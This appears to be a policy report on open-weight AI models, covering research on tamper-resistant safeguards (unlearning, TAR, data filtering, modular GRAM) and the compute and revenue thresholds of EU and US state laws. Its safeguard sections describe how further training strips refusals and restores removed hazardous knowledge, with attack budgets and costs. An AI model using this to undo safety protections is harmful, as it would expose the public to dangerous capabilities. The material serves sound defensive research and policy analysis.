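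The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the American exemption on related grounds. It argues that open and closed models have different lifecycles, so treating them identically would "create paperwork without producing equal protection".

Dividing duties according to who controls the model works well when a hospital or bank runs it, but badly when a criminal runs a private copy, because the criminal has complete control of the model and no intention of monitoring it.

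Özcan and colleagues therefore want developers to publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks. For models without such evidence, they suggest limiting downloads to vetted researchers, as is done with some medical databases, or letting researchers work with a model without receiving its weights. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

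An irreversible release might justify more testing because a hidden fault can cause harm for longer. Suppose such a fault would cause €100,000 of harm a month, and a test has a 10% chance of revealing it. If a closed developer would otherwise find and fix the fault within a month, the test prevents €10,000 of expected harm. If copies of an open model would stay in use for two years, it prevents €240,000. The argument is weaker if an equally capable model is already available for download, because holding back another one then prevents little harm.

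MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants open and closed models to face the same reviews, rather than stricter ones for open models, and wants the government to ban any model that fails. Users can strip out an open model's safeguards, but he argues that fine-tuning or distillation can remove a closed model's safeguards too. This comparison is only partly convincing, because the developer of a closed model can watch for both on its servers and cut off the customer responsible.

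MacCarthy's answer to the objection that nobody could enforce a ban is stronger. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on a large company's cloud, and American law can reach both. Few people could run Kimi K3 at home, since its weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter. A ban would do much less to stop a small model that fits on a laptop. MacCarthy concedes that foreign hosts would remain a problem and hopes for cooperation with China.

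Slater's principle doesn't rule out requiring tests before release, because the developer still controls the model at that stage. The disagreement is over whether a developer should do additional testing to make up for the control it is about to lose. That testing would be a cost of releasing weights. A developer that also sells access could offer the model on its own servers before publishing the weights, which would bring in revenue and give it time to watch for misuse. Moonshot already left 11 days between announcing Kimi K3 and the date it promised for the weights.

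## Whether safeguards can survive modification of open weights

Losing control of a published model would matter much less if nobody could restore the abilities its developer had removed. Tamper-resistant safeguards are protections meant to survive further training. Critics often argue that they are infeasible, and experiments so far largely support this for protections added to a finished model. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model during training works better, but researchers have shown this only on small models and against attacks that used few resources.

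### What a safeguard has to withstand

No safeguard can survive unlimited further training, because someone with enough data and computing power could teach a model anything, or train a new one without safeguards. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) therefore exclude attackers who would spend a significant fraction of the original training cost.

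Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare the problem to rating a safe. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model would specify the attacker's budget in money, data or training steps (adjustments to the weights, each made after the model processes a batch of examples), and how much of the dangerous ability may return within that budget. It would also have to cover how much useful ability remains, since a developer could make any model harmless by replacing its weights with random numbers.

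The dangerous ability is hard to measure too. Several of the studies below use WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge that is related to biological, chemical and computer attacks but not hazardous in itself. Random guessing scores 25%, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so it used stricter versions of the test. Qi and colleagues found that a model's score is sometimes unrelated to whether it has really lost the knowledge.

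### Refusal training

Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests by showing them examples of refusals or rewarding them for refusing. This changes the models' answers but not their knowledge, so further training can change the answers back.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. They tuned each attack to do as much damage as possible without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. They rated the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to more compliant, specific and convincing answers. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one of the attacks. In a smaller test, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.86 and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93, so the larger models were no harder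 to tamper with.

### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. The developer collects texts on a dangerous topic and trains the model until its internal processing of them resembles noise, while also training it on other texts to preserve its useful abilities.

Unlearning usually does little harm to a model's useful abilities, but the effect does not last. Tamirisa and colleagues applied an unlearning method called RMU to Llama-3-8B. The model's score on the biology questions fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, while its score on unrelated subjects fell by only 1.5 points. After simulated attackers trained the model further, its biology score averaged 64.9%, recovering most of the loss.

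*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that unlearning tends to obscure hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. It cites research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) takes on the different task of stopping a released model from acquiring a chosen ability through later training on harmless data.

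### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make unlearning last by attacking the model repeatedly while they trained it. Their method, called TAR, works as follows:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning safeguard to the finished model.
2. Simulate an attacker who trains the model for 64 steps to recover the knowledge.
3. Measure how much the attacked model knows, and adjust the weights from before the attack so that a similar attack would recover less.
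4. In the same adjustment, keep the model's performance on harmless text close to what it was.
5. Repeat this for 750 rounds, varying the attack.

In symbols, the developer looks for weights *θ* that minimise

*a* × average of *D*(attack(*θ*)) + *b* × *U*(*θ*).

*D* is low when the model knows little about the dangerous topic, and *U* is low when it does well on everything else. The numbers *a* and *b* set how much each goal counts (4 and 1 for biology). Ordinary unlearning would use *D*(*θ*), which measures the model's knowledge before any attack, whereas TAR measures that knowledge after an attack.

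The choice of *D* made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making large errors on dangerous text, as earlier work had done, it resisted only the first few steps of an attack. When they rewarded it for being uncertain about which word comes next, it eventually resisted the simulated attacks from start to finish.

They then tested the model against 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The biology results for Llama-3-8B were:

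| Safeguard | Unrelated subjects | Biology test before attacks | Biology test after attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR kept most of the knowledge out, but the model lost 12.6 points on unrelated subjects. The average loss across biology, chemistry and computer security was 10.6 points. Few commercial developers would accept such a loss, since it could make their model worse than a rival's older one.

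Qi and colleagues then re-examined TAR and a similar defence called RepNoise, whose results had looked even better than TAR's. A 7-billion-parameter model with RepNoise still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Its general knowledge score fell only from 0.46 to 0.45, according to *Representation Noising* (2024).

Neither defence held up well under small changes to the test. The original RepNoise experiment always presented the attacker's training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran the attack several times, and this alone could make the defence fail. Random variation between runs could also defeat TAR. Using different software for the same attack or slightly changing the format of the test questions also weakened the defences. Qi and colleagues say the methods may still raise an attacker's costs, but they advise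 developers to claim no more than they have tested. They say TAR's developers originally claimed it could resist up to 5,000 steps. The revised TAR paper, which cites their work, claims resistance to hundreds.

This gap between claims and independent results is common. According to Hossain and colleagues, the review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand only several hundred.

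Hossain and colleagues' own tests support this. A published TAR model scored about 0.18 on their general knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the original, partly because some answers were in the wrong format. In return, TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by only 0.12. They also rebuilt seven defences, including TAR, and applied them to three 8-billion-parameter models, but none of the defences withstood full-strength attacks. One carefully tuned defence cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps and mostly harmless data. Such a defence might keep a start-up from accidentally damaging a model, but it would not stop a determined attacker.

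However, *TamperBench* measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, while TAR's best results were for removing knowledge. Hossain and colleagues also did not test models that had never learned the dangerous material.

### Removing dangerous material before training

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, filtered the training data instead. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. A simple program then flagged any training document containing at least two of these terms, which amounted to 8% to 9% of all documents. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then identify which flagged documents were about the dangerous topics.

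They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They removed every flagged document from one model's training data. For another, they used the classifier in the final stage of training, and it restored nearly half of the documents flagged in that stage. Neither model did measurably worse on unrelated tests.

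O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. Filtering resisted this more than ten times as well as safeguards added after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered knowledge either, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a safeguard that works much like unlearning.

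This is the best evidence against the claim that tamper resistance is infeasible, but the attack it tested was cheap. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips and used about 0.06% as much text as the original training. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the cost at about $200. The result therefore shows protection only against someone with suitable texts, some technical skill and $200. A terrorist group could spend far more, and it isn't safe to assume that the knowledge would stay out of the model if an attacker spent $20,000.

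Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model's safeguards held when the attacker combined further training with supplied passages.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the dangerous text can read it without a model's help. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that experts are better than non-experts at searching the web for answers in their field. A filtered model might likewise be worse at finding and using dangerous information, but nobody had tested this directly on large models. The review found no tamper-resistant defence against models that look information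 up.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data to mislead the model. This didn't clearly help, and further training on the false texts often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities, so a developer that wants to offer virology abilities to vetted laboratories but not to the public would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both from one training run. The firm AE Studio and Anthropic collaborated on the research.

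A method called GRAM adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. Training on a virology paper always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared parts of the model. Training on general text updates the shared parts and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the model learns to work with or without it. Virology knowledge therefore collects mostly in its own module. The developer can delete that module before publishing the weights and keep it in a version for trusted users.

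In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did, with little effect on the rest of the model. Producing the five versions they compared took five training runs with filtering and one with GRAM. The modules added at most 10% to the active parameters in the layers that contained them.

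GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing, which matters because nobody can label a huge dataset perfectly. Roland and colleagues measured a model's remaining ability in the subjects meant to be removed as the share of ordinary training that would have produced the same performance. When they labelled only half the data, that share was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. These figures are based on how well a model predicts the next word, so some of the remaining ability is general knowledge of English rather than virology.

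Roland and colleagues ran much weaker tampering tests than those in *Deep Ignorance*. They retrained their models on only about 0.5 million tokens per subject, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as filtering did, but Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

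When the experiment was repeated on seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, resistance increased with size. But the attacker had the same amount of data each time, which is a smaller fraction of a larger model's training data. The trend therefore doesn't show that a larger model would resist an attacker who also had more data.

In his July post, Dario Amodei cited this research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company hasn't used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. Some dangerous knowledge may be too closely tied to useful knowledge to separate. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

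*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) later applied the underlying technique to larger models, of 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, but to remove unwanted behaviour instead of knowledge. It added modules to a finished model and left the original weights unchanged, so any dangerous knowledge already in them would remain. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into removable "experts", the specialised parts that many large models already contain.

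### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a much larger, commercial example. The company announced the model in late October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. It had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

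Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than K3. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot gave up some performance for safety, but the new model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

The effect was probably so small for two reasons. First, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Leaving material out of that later training could not erase what the base model already knew. Second, hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve. A developer selling a programming assistant can leave out papers on dangerous biological viruses without making the model worse at writing software, but it can't leave out programming.

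The scores also apply only to the model as Moonshot trained it. They don't measure how much further training it would take to recover the 9.5 points, so the case shows that a large developer will reduce a dangerous ability but leaves open whether the reduction would last.

### Who can afford each method

| Method | Largest model in the tests described here | Further training withstood | Main cost to the developer | Who can apply it |
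|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 70 billion parameters | Very little | Already standard practice | Anyone with the weights |
| Unlearning | 8 billion | Very little | Slight loss of useful ability | Anyone with the weights |
| TAR | 8 billion | Hundreds of steps claimed; less in some outside tests | Many simulated attacks; large loss of useful ability | Anyone with the weights and enough computing power |
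| Data filtering | 6.9 billion | 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens | Labelled examples and a pass through all the data | Only a developer training from scratch |
| GRAM | 5 billion | About 0.5 million tokens per subject | A more complicated training process | Only a developer training from scratch |

A downstream modifier such as Nous Research therefore cannot use the two methods with the best results, because it starts from weights that another company has already trained. It can add refusal training or unlearning, but an attacker can easily undo both. If a law required safeguards that survive tampering, a downstream modifier could comply only by choosing a base model for which Meta, Alibaba or another large developer had filtered the training data.

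For a developer that does train from scratch, filtering is fairly cheap. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model, but the increase in cost may be larger. The filtering took 1.5 days on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost about $8,600 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. Training one of the models would take roughly 16,000 chip-hours and cost $48,000 if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. By this estimate, filtering adds about 18% to the cost of a single model.

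That percentage falls as models grow. The cost of filtering depends on the amount of text, while the cost of training depends on the amount of text multiplied by the size of the model. Training a model ten times as large on the same data would cost about ten times as much, but filtering the data would cost the same, so filtering would add less than 2%. Large firms have the same advantage with other fixed costs, though many start-ups can afford this one.

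The timing of filtering matters more than its price. A small developer that plans ahead pays the $8,600 for filtering, but one that discovers the need after training must also train again, which brings the total to about $57,000. Retraining a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost far more, which may be why Moonshot changed only the later stages.

Developers can also share much of the work. O'Brien and colleagues published their code, data and models, so other developers worried about biology can build on them. Academic groups can use the models for their own experiments on filtering. Filtering for each new danger would still require its own list of terms and labelled examples.

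GRAM is most useful to a developer that wants several versions of a model. A company like Moonshot, which sells access to its models and also publishes weights, could offer the full version to vetted customers and publish one without the dangerous modules. A non-profit that publishes a single version could get much the same result by filtering its training data, unless the data were poorly labeled.

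The loss of useful knowledge also affects some firms more than others. A start-up that uses an open model to answer customers' questions doesn't need virology, and ordinary further training is unlikely to weaken the model's safeguards. A start-up designing vaccines might need the knowledge the developer removed. To restore it, the start-up would have to do the same kind of training as an attacker, so a safeguard that resists attackers will also resist the start-up. It could instead pay for a closed model that includes the knowledge, if the seller is willing to vet a small and unknown firm.

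## How legal thresholds decide which developers are covered

Legal thresholds determine whether a developer has to pay most of the costs described so far. Some measure the model, by the computation or money used to train it or by what it can do in tests. Others measure the company, by its revenue, research spending or number of employees. A ten-person start-up that spends $100 million training one model could therefore be covered under a computation threshold but exempt under one based on staff numbers.

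### Training computation

The usual estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the total FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

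6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models *N* counts only the parameters in use. The formula also leaves out the computation a model uses to generate practice answers in later training, so a developer close to a threshold needs detailed records of its computation instead of relying on this estimate.

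To convert computation into money, suppose a chip can do at most 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, roughly the top speed of Nvidia's H100 in a number format common in training. Suppose also, as in the earlier estimate for data filtering, that it averages 40% of that speed and rents for $3 an hour. Each $3 chip-hour then supplies 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP.

| Computation | Where it matters | Chip-hours | Cost | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
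|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU indicator of a general-purpose model | 69,000 | $210,000 | 32 |
| 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | The example above | 4.4 million | $13 million | 2,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU presumption of systemic risk | 6.9 million | $21 million | 3,200 |
| 10^26 FLOP | California, New York and Illinois | 69 million | $210 million | 32,000 |

These figures cover one successful training run and exclude salaries, data and failed experiments. Newer chips or a less precise number format could halve them, while running the chips at 30% of top speed would raise them by a third.

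Many small firms and some university groups can afford the $210,000 it takes to reach the lowest EU threshold. Some academic models still fall below it. The 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained to test data filtering took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP each, less than a quarter of the threshold.

A well-funded start-up might reach 10^25 FLOP. Guido Appenzeller, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, says in the firm's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* that a couple of PhD students can sometimes raise more than $100 million. If they spent $100 million on one training run, they could reach about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold and below the American one. In practice they would have much less for the final run. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) estimates that as much as 90% of the cost of developing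 a model comes before that run. At 90%, they would have $10 million left, enough for about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP requires at least the resources of a company like Moonshot.

Faster chips make any fixed threshold cheaper to reach. Appenzeller calls a number written into law a "time bomb", since AI chips have become about a thousand times faster in ten years, and predicts that a hobbyist will eventually be able to cross one with a single chip. That is a long way off for 10^26 FLOP, which would take one H100 about 7,900 years at the speed assumed here and a chip a thousand times faster about eight years. But if the faster chip also rented for $3 an hour, the run would cost only $210,000. A small start-up could afford that, and could finish sooner by renting many chips at once.

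### The thresholds in current law

The EU thresholds below come from the AI Act and the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose models. The US thresholds come from the three state laws, including the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended in 2026.

| Rule | Test of the model | Test of the company | Duties above the threshold |
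|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model (binding) | More than 10^23 FLOP, and able to generate language, or images or video from text; an indicator with exceptions | None | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU, systemic risk (binding) | More than 10^25 FLOP, which the provider can contest, or designation by the Commission | None | Also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
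| California SB 53 (binding) | More than 10^26 FLOP | None for basic duties; for the rest, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | Basic: short transparency report and incident reports. Full: also a safety framework and risk summaries |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same | Same; exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state | Similar, plus a filing and a fee for large developers |
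| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same | Same | Similar, plus a filing, a fee and, from 2028, a yearly audit for large developers |

The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because training a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset typically takes about that much compute. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the guidelines illustrate the threshold with eight models of 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A versatile model can count as general-purpose even if it is below the threshold, and a model above it can be excluded if it is good at only one thing. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the law, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one.

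The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A university group that never releases its model therefore has none of the duties attached to general-purpose models, however much computation it uses. Publishing the weights for download in the EU ends this exemption, because the Commission counts this as placing the model on the market.

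Far fewer models pass the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, reports that only three had done so by May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers rarely publish these figures, so the list may be incomplete. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above the American threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

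A start-up that passed 10^26 FLOP with less than $500 million in revenue would have only the basic state duties. These would be hard to enforce in New York and Illinois, because both laws' main civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation, apply only to large frontier developers.

### What counts towards the total

What developers must count can matter as much as the number in the law. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that developers count everything they spend on a project, including abandoned versions and any larger model trained to teach the final one. Guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would leave out abandoned versions. If nine tenths of a project's computation comes before the final run, as Appenzeller and Perault estimate for cost, a final run of 10^25 FLOP would count as 10^26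 under Casper and colleagues' rule. Many more start-ups would then be covered.

The state laws count computation from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material change toward the threshold. Their definitions do not mention failed experiments or teacher models (models whose outputs are used to train another model). A developer could therefore use most of its computation to train a teacher, then distill it into a released model that stays under the threshold.

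A developer can also stop training just below the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP uses only 1% less computation and probably makes the model very slightly less capable. Large companies benefit most from this, because they avoid the full set of duties, while smaller developers avoid only a short report.

Training a model to refuse criminal requests usually takes little computation compared with the original run, so including it in the total would rarely decide whether a model is covered. If it does count, however, a developer near the threshold has a reason to do less of it. Casper and colleagues would exclude work that only reduces risks to society, provided the developer justifies each exclusion in a report that auditors can check. The state definitions have no such exclusion.

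### Training cost

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 FLOP and the computing cost at least $100 million. The first version of New York's law used the same two tests. On the assumptions above, a run of that size costs $210 million, so the cost test would at first have excluded no model above 10^26 FLOP. Once prices had fallen by more than half, some of those models would have cost less than $100 million and no longer been covered. A cost threshold therefore exempts larger training runs as chips improve, which protects small developers but also exempts increasingly powerful models.

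Casper and colleagues would cover a developer that meets either the spending test or the computation test, because developers can trade one for the other. Paying people to write training examples is expensive but uses no computation, while generating them with a model costs little but uses a lot of computation. A law that requires both tests to be met, as SB 1047 did, lets a developer avoid coverage by staying below either threshold.

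Cost is also harder to measure than computation. Casper and colleagues point out that the Chinese firm DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million for its V3 model, a figure that excludes the cost of R1, the stronger model whose outputs helped train it. Appenzeller and Perault give a more extreme example, a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek further trained on about a million worked answers from R1. They put the final training run at under $1,000 and the total, including all the related research at both companies, at close to $1 billion. By the formula above, the run would cost about $4,400 if the answers averaged 5,000 tokens, which is still a tiny fraction of the total.

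Casper and colleagues also ask whose total should include the money when several companies contribute to a model. If a start-up spends $10 million improving a model that cost another developer $40 million, the improved model could count as a $10 million or a $50 million project. The start-up may have no way to find out the $40 million figure. Casper and colleagues propose leaving out open resources that a developer obtains free from others. They suggest an exception for resources that the same developer released recently, for example in the previous six months, so that a company can't publish a half-finished model and then start counting from zero.

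### Revenue

A revenue threshold uses a figure that companies already calculate for their accounts. Appenzeller and Perault argue that it is also fairer than a threshold based on training spending, because a company with substantial sales can afford lawyers and auditors, whereas spending on training shows only that a start-up is trying to compete. They want lawmakers to regulate products that people use and leave research unregulated.

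a16z invests in AI start-ups and gains if those companies avoid compliance costs. That doesn't make the argument about ability to pay wrong, but it helps explain how high some of the suggested thresholds are. Appenzeller and Perault reject a Colorado proposal to exempt only developers with less than $5 million in revenue, which would indeed cover many start-ups. They speak more favourably of a Texas proposal set at $100 billion. When their essay appeared in May 2025, that figure would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic as well.

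Even the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws may be too low for a16z. The firm cites a company with few employees that reached a yearly sales rate of $500 million after about 15 months, and says California's law would put it in the same category as Google. This is probably wrong for two reasons. A yearly rate scales recent sales up to a full year, but the law's threshold applies to revenue in the previous calendar year. If sales had risen steadily from zero, the company would have taken in only about $310 million over the whole 15 months. To be covered, it would also have to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, which most companies that build AI products never do.

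The main weakness of a revenue test is that revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A model that can help someone build a weapon can do so whether its developer earned $5 million or $5 billion last year. California's legislature conceded in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A laboratory with billions from investors and no product on sale would count as small in all three states.

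Revenue is a particularly poor guide to how many people use an open-weight model. A non-profit can have millions of downloads and no sales, and Moonshot's sales in April were still well below the state laws' threshold. Affiliates' revenue counts only where one company controls the other or both have the same owner, so Alibaba's investment in Moonshot would not by itself add Alibaba's sales to Moonshot's total.

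The state laws address the objection by combining the two tests, using computation as a rough sign of danger and revenue as a sign of ability to pay. New York originally defined large developers by computation, but a 2026 amendment replaced that definition with the $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

A company whose revenue first passed $500 million during 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2028, and Illinois's yearly audit duty would not apply to it until about the end of March. The company would also owe a pro rata share of Illinois's costs of running the scheme, but the Illinois General Assembly did not specify whether shares are equal or based on size. If they are equal, a company that had just qualified would pay as much as Google.

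### Research spending and staff numbers

A test based on research spending, like the one in the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, would cover a well-funded lab with no sales. Michigan's HB 4668 uses a narrower test that counts only spending on computing. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer had also spent more than $100 million on computing for its models in the previous 12 months. A start-up that trained one $20 million model a year would be exempt, but a company that trained a cheaper model after a long series of expensive experiments would be covered.

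Companies have some freedom in deciding which salaries and computing bills count as research, so one near a research spending threshold could stay under it by recording some of them as customer support. A broad definition of research would also include safety research, so hiring people to test models for danger could push a company over the threshold.

Staff numbers are easier to check but work poorly as a threshold for AI companies. Appenzeller describes start-ups of seven people, most with doctorates, that spend much of their investors' money on computing. A staff threshold would exempt them even if they trained one of the world's strongest models, and it might cover a 300-person software company that trains no large models. A company could also stay under the threshold by using contractors. The EU uses staff numbers, together with limits on turnover or balance sheet, mainly to decide which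 covered firms get lighter duties.

### Tested capability

A capability threshold depends directly on whether a model can do something dangerous or matches the best models available. It exempts weak models regardless of developer or cost, and in principle it also covers a cheap model that turns out to be powerful.

The EU also considers a model's capability, which can override its computation threshold in either direction. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is not that capable. This could help an inexperienced start-up that trains inefficiently and spends heavily on computation for a mediocre model. But the start-up must still notify the Commission within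 two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and its extra duties last until the Commission accepts its arguments. It therefore has to pay for evidence that the duties shouldn't apply, and perhaps for some compliance work in the meantime.

Capability is hard to use as the only threshold because a developer can't be sure how capable a model will be until it has been trained, whereas the developer can estimate the amount of computation before training starts. Test scores also depend on the tester's effort. A developer that wants a low score can ask the questions badly or train the model to do poorly on that test, and outsiders may find this hard to detect.

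California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Thresholds based on computation and revenue meet all three criteria better than thresholds based on capability, so the department will probably recommend keeping them, perhaps with new numbers. The European Commission has a similar duty to update its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that it had not committed to a change.

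### Start-ups that modify an open model

A start-up may fine-tune an open model, which means training it a little further on the start-up's own data. If the law counted all the computation already used to train the model toward the start-up's total, a start-up that spent a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning could have the same duties as a frontier developer.

As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines treat a developer that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as the provider of a new model only if the changes use more than a third of the original model's training computation. Even then, the developer has to document only its own changes and the data it added. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the rule doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later changes always count as part of the same model.

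For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, a third of the original training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A start-up that fine-tuned the model on 10 billion tokens would use about 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the original compute, and spend about $9,000. To become a provider, it would have to train on 5 trillion tokens and spend about $4.4 million. Hardly any start-up that adapts a model for lawyers or doctors will use close to that much compute.

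The result can be harsher when nobody knows how much computation the original model took. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a modifier who can't be expected to know or estimate the figure instead uses a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about $7 million of computing, if the model has systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, the substitute is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about $70,000, which a serious fine-tuning project could exceed. Developers of open models can spare their users this problem by publishing the number of parameters and training tokens, which users can use to estimate the computation.

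SB 1047 had a separate $10 million spending threshold for developers who modified an existing model. The three current state laws have no such threshold, and their wording is less clear. All three count the original training run toward a model's total training compute, so a fine-tuned copy of a model above 10^26 FLOP also exceeds that figure. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the total as cumulative.

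California and New York define a frontier *developer* as someone who trains a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. This most naturally means that the developer must use that much themselves, which would leave out a start-up that adds $9,000 of fine-tuning to an existing model. Illinois instead refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". This probably means the same thing, and Latham & Watkins call the three states' definitions materially identical, but the Illinois wording gives weaker support for the argument that someone who only modifies a model isn't covered.

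If a court read the Illinois law more broadly, a start-up with revenue below $500 million would be little affected because it would have only the basic duties. The broader reading matters more to an established company with a small AI team, since the revenue test counts all of a company's sales, not just those from AI. Under that reading, a bank or retailer that fine-tuned an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and released it to customers could need a safety framework and a yearly audit, even if it had spent only a few thousand dollars on the fine-tuning.

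## Capable models trained below the thresholds

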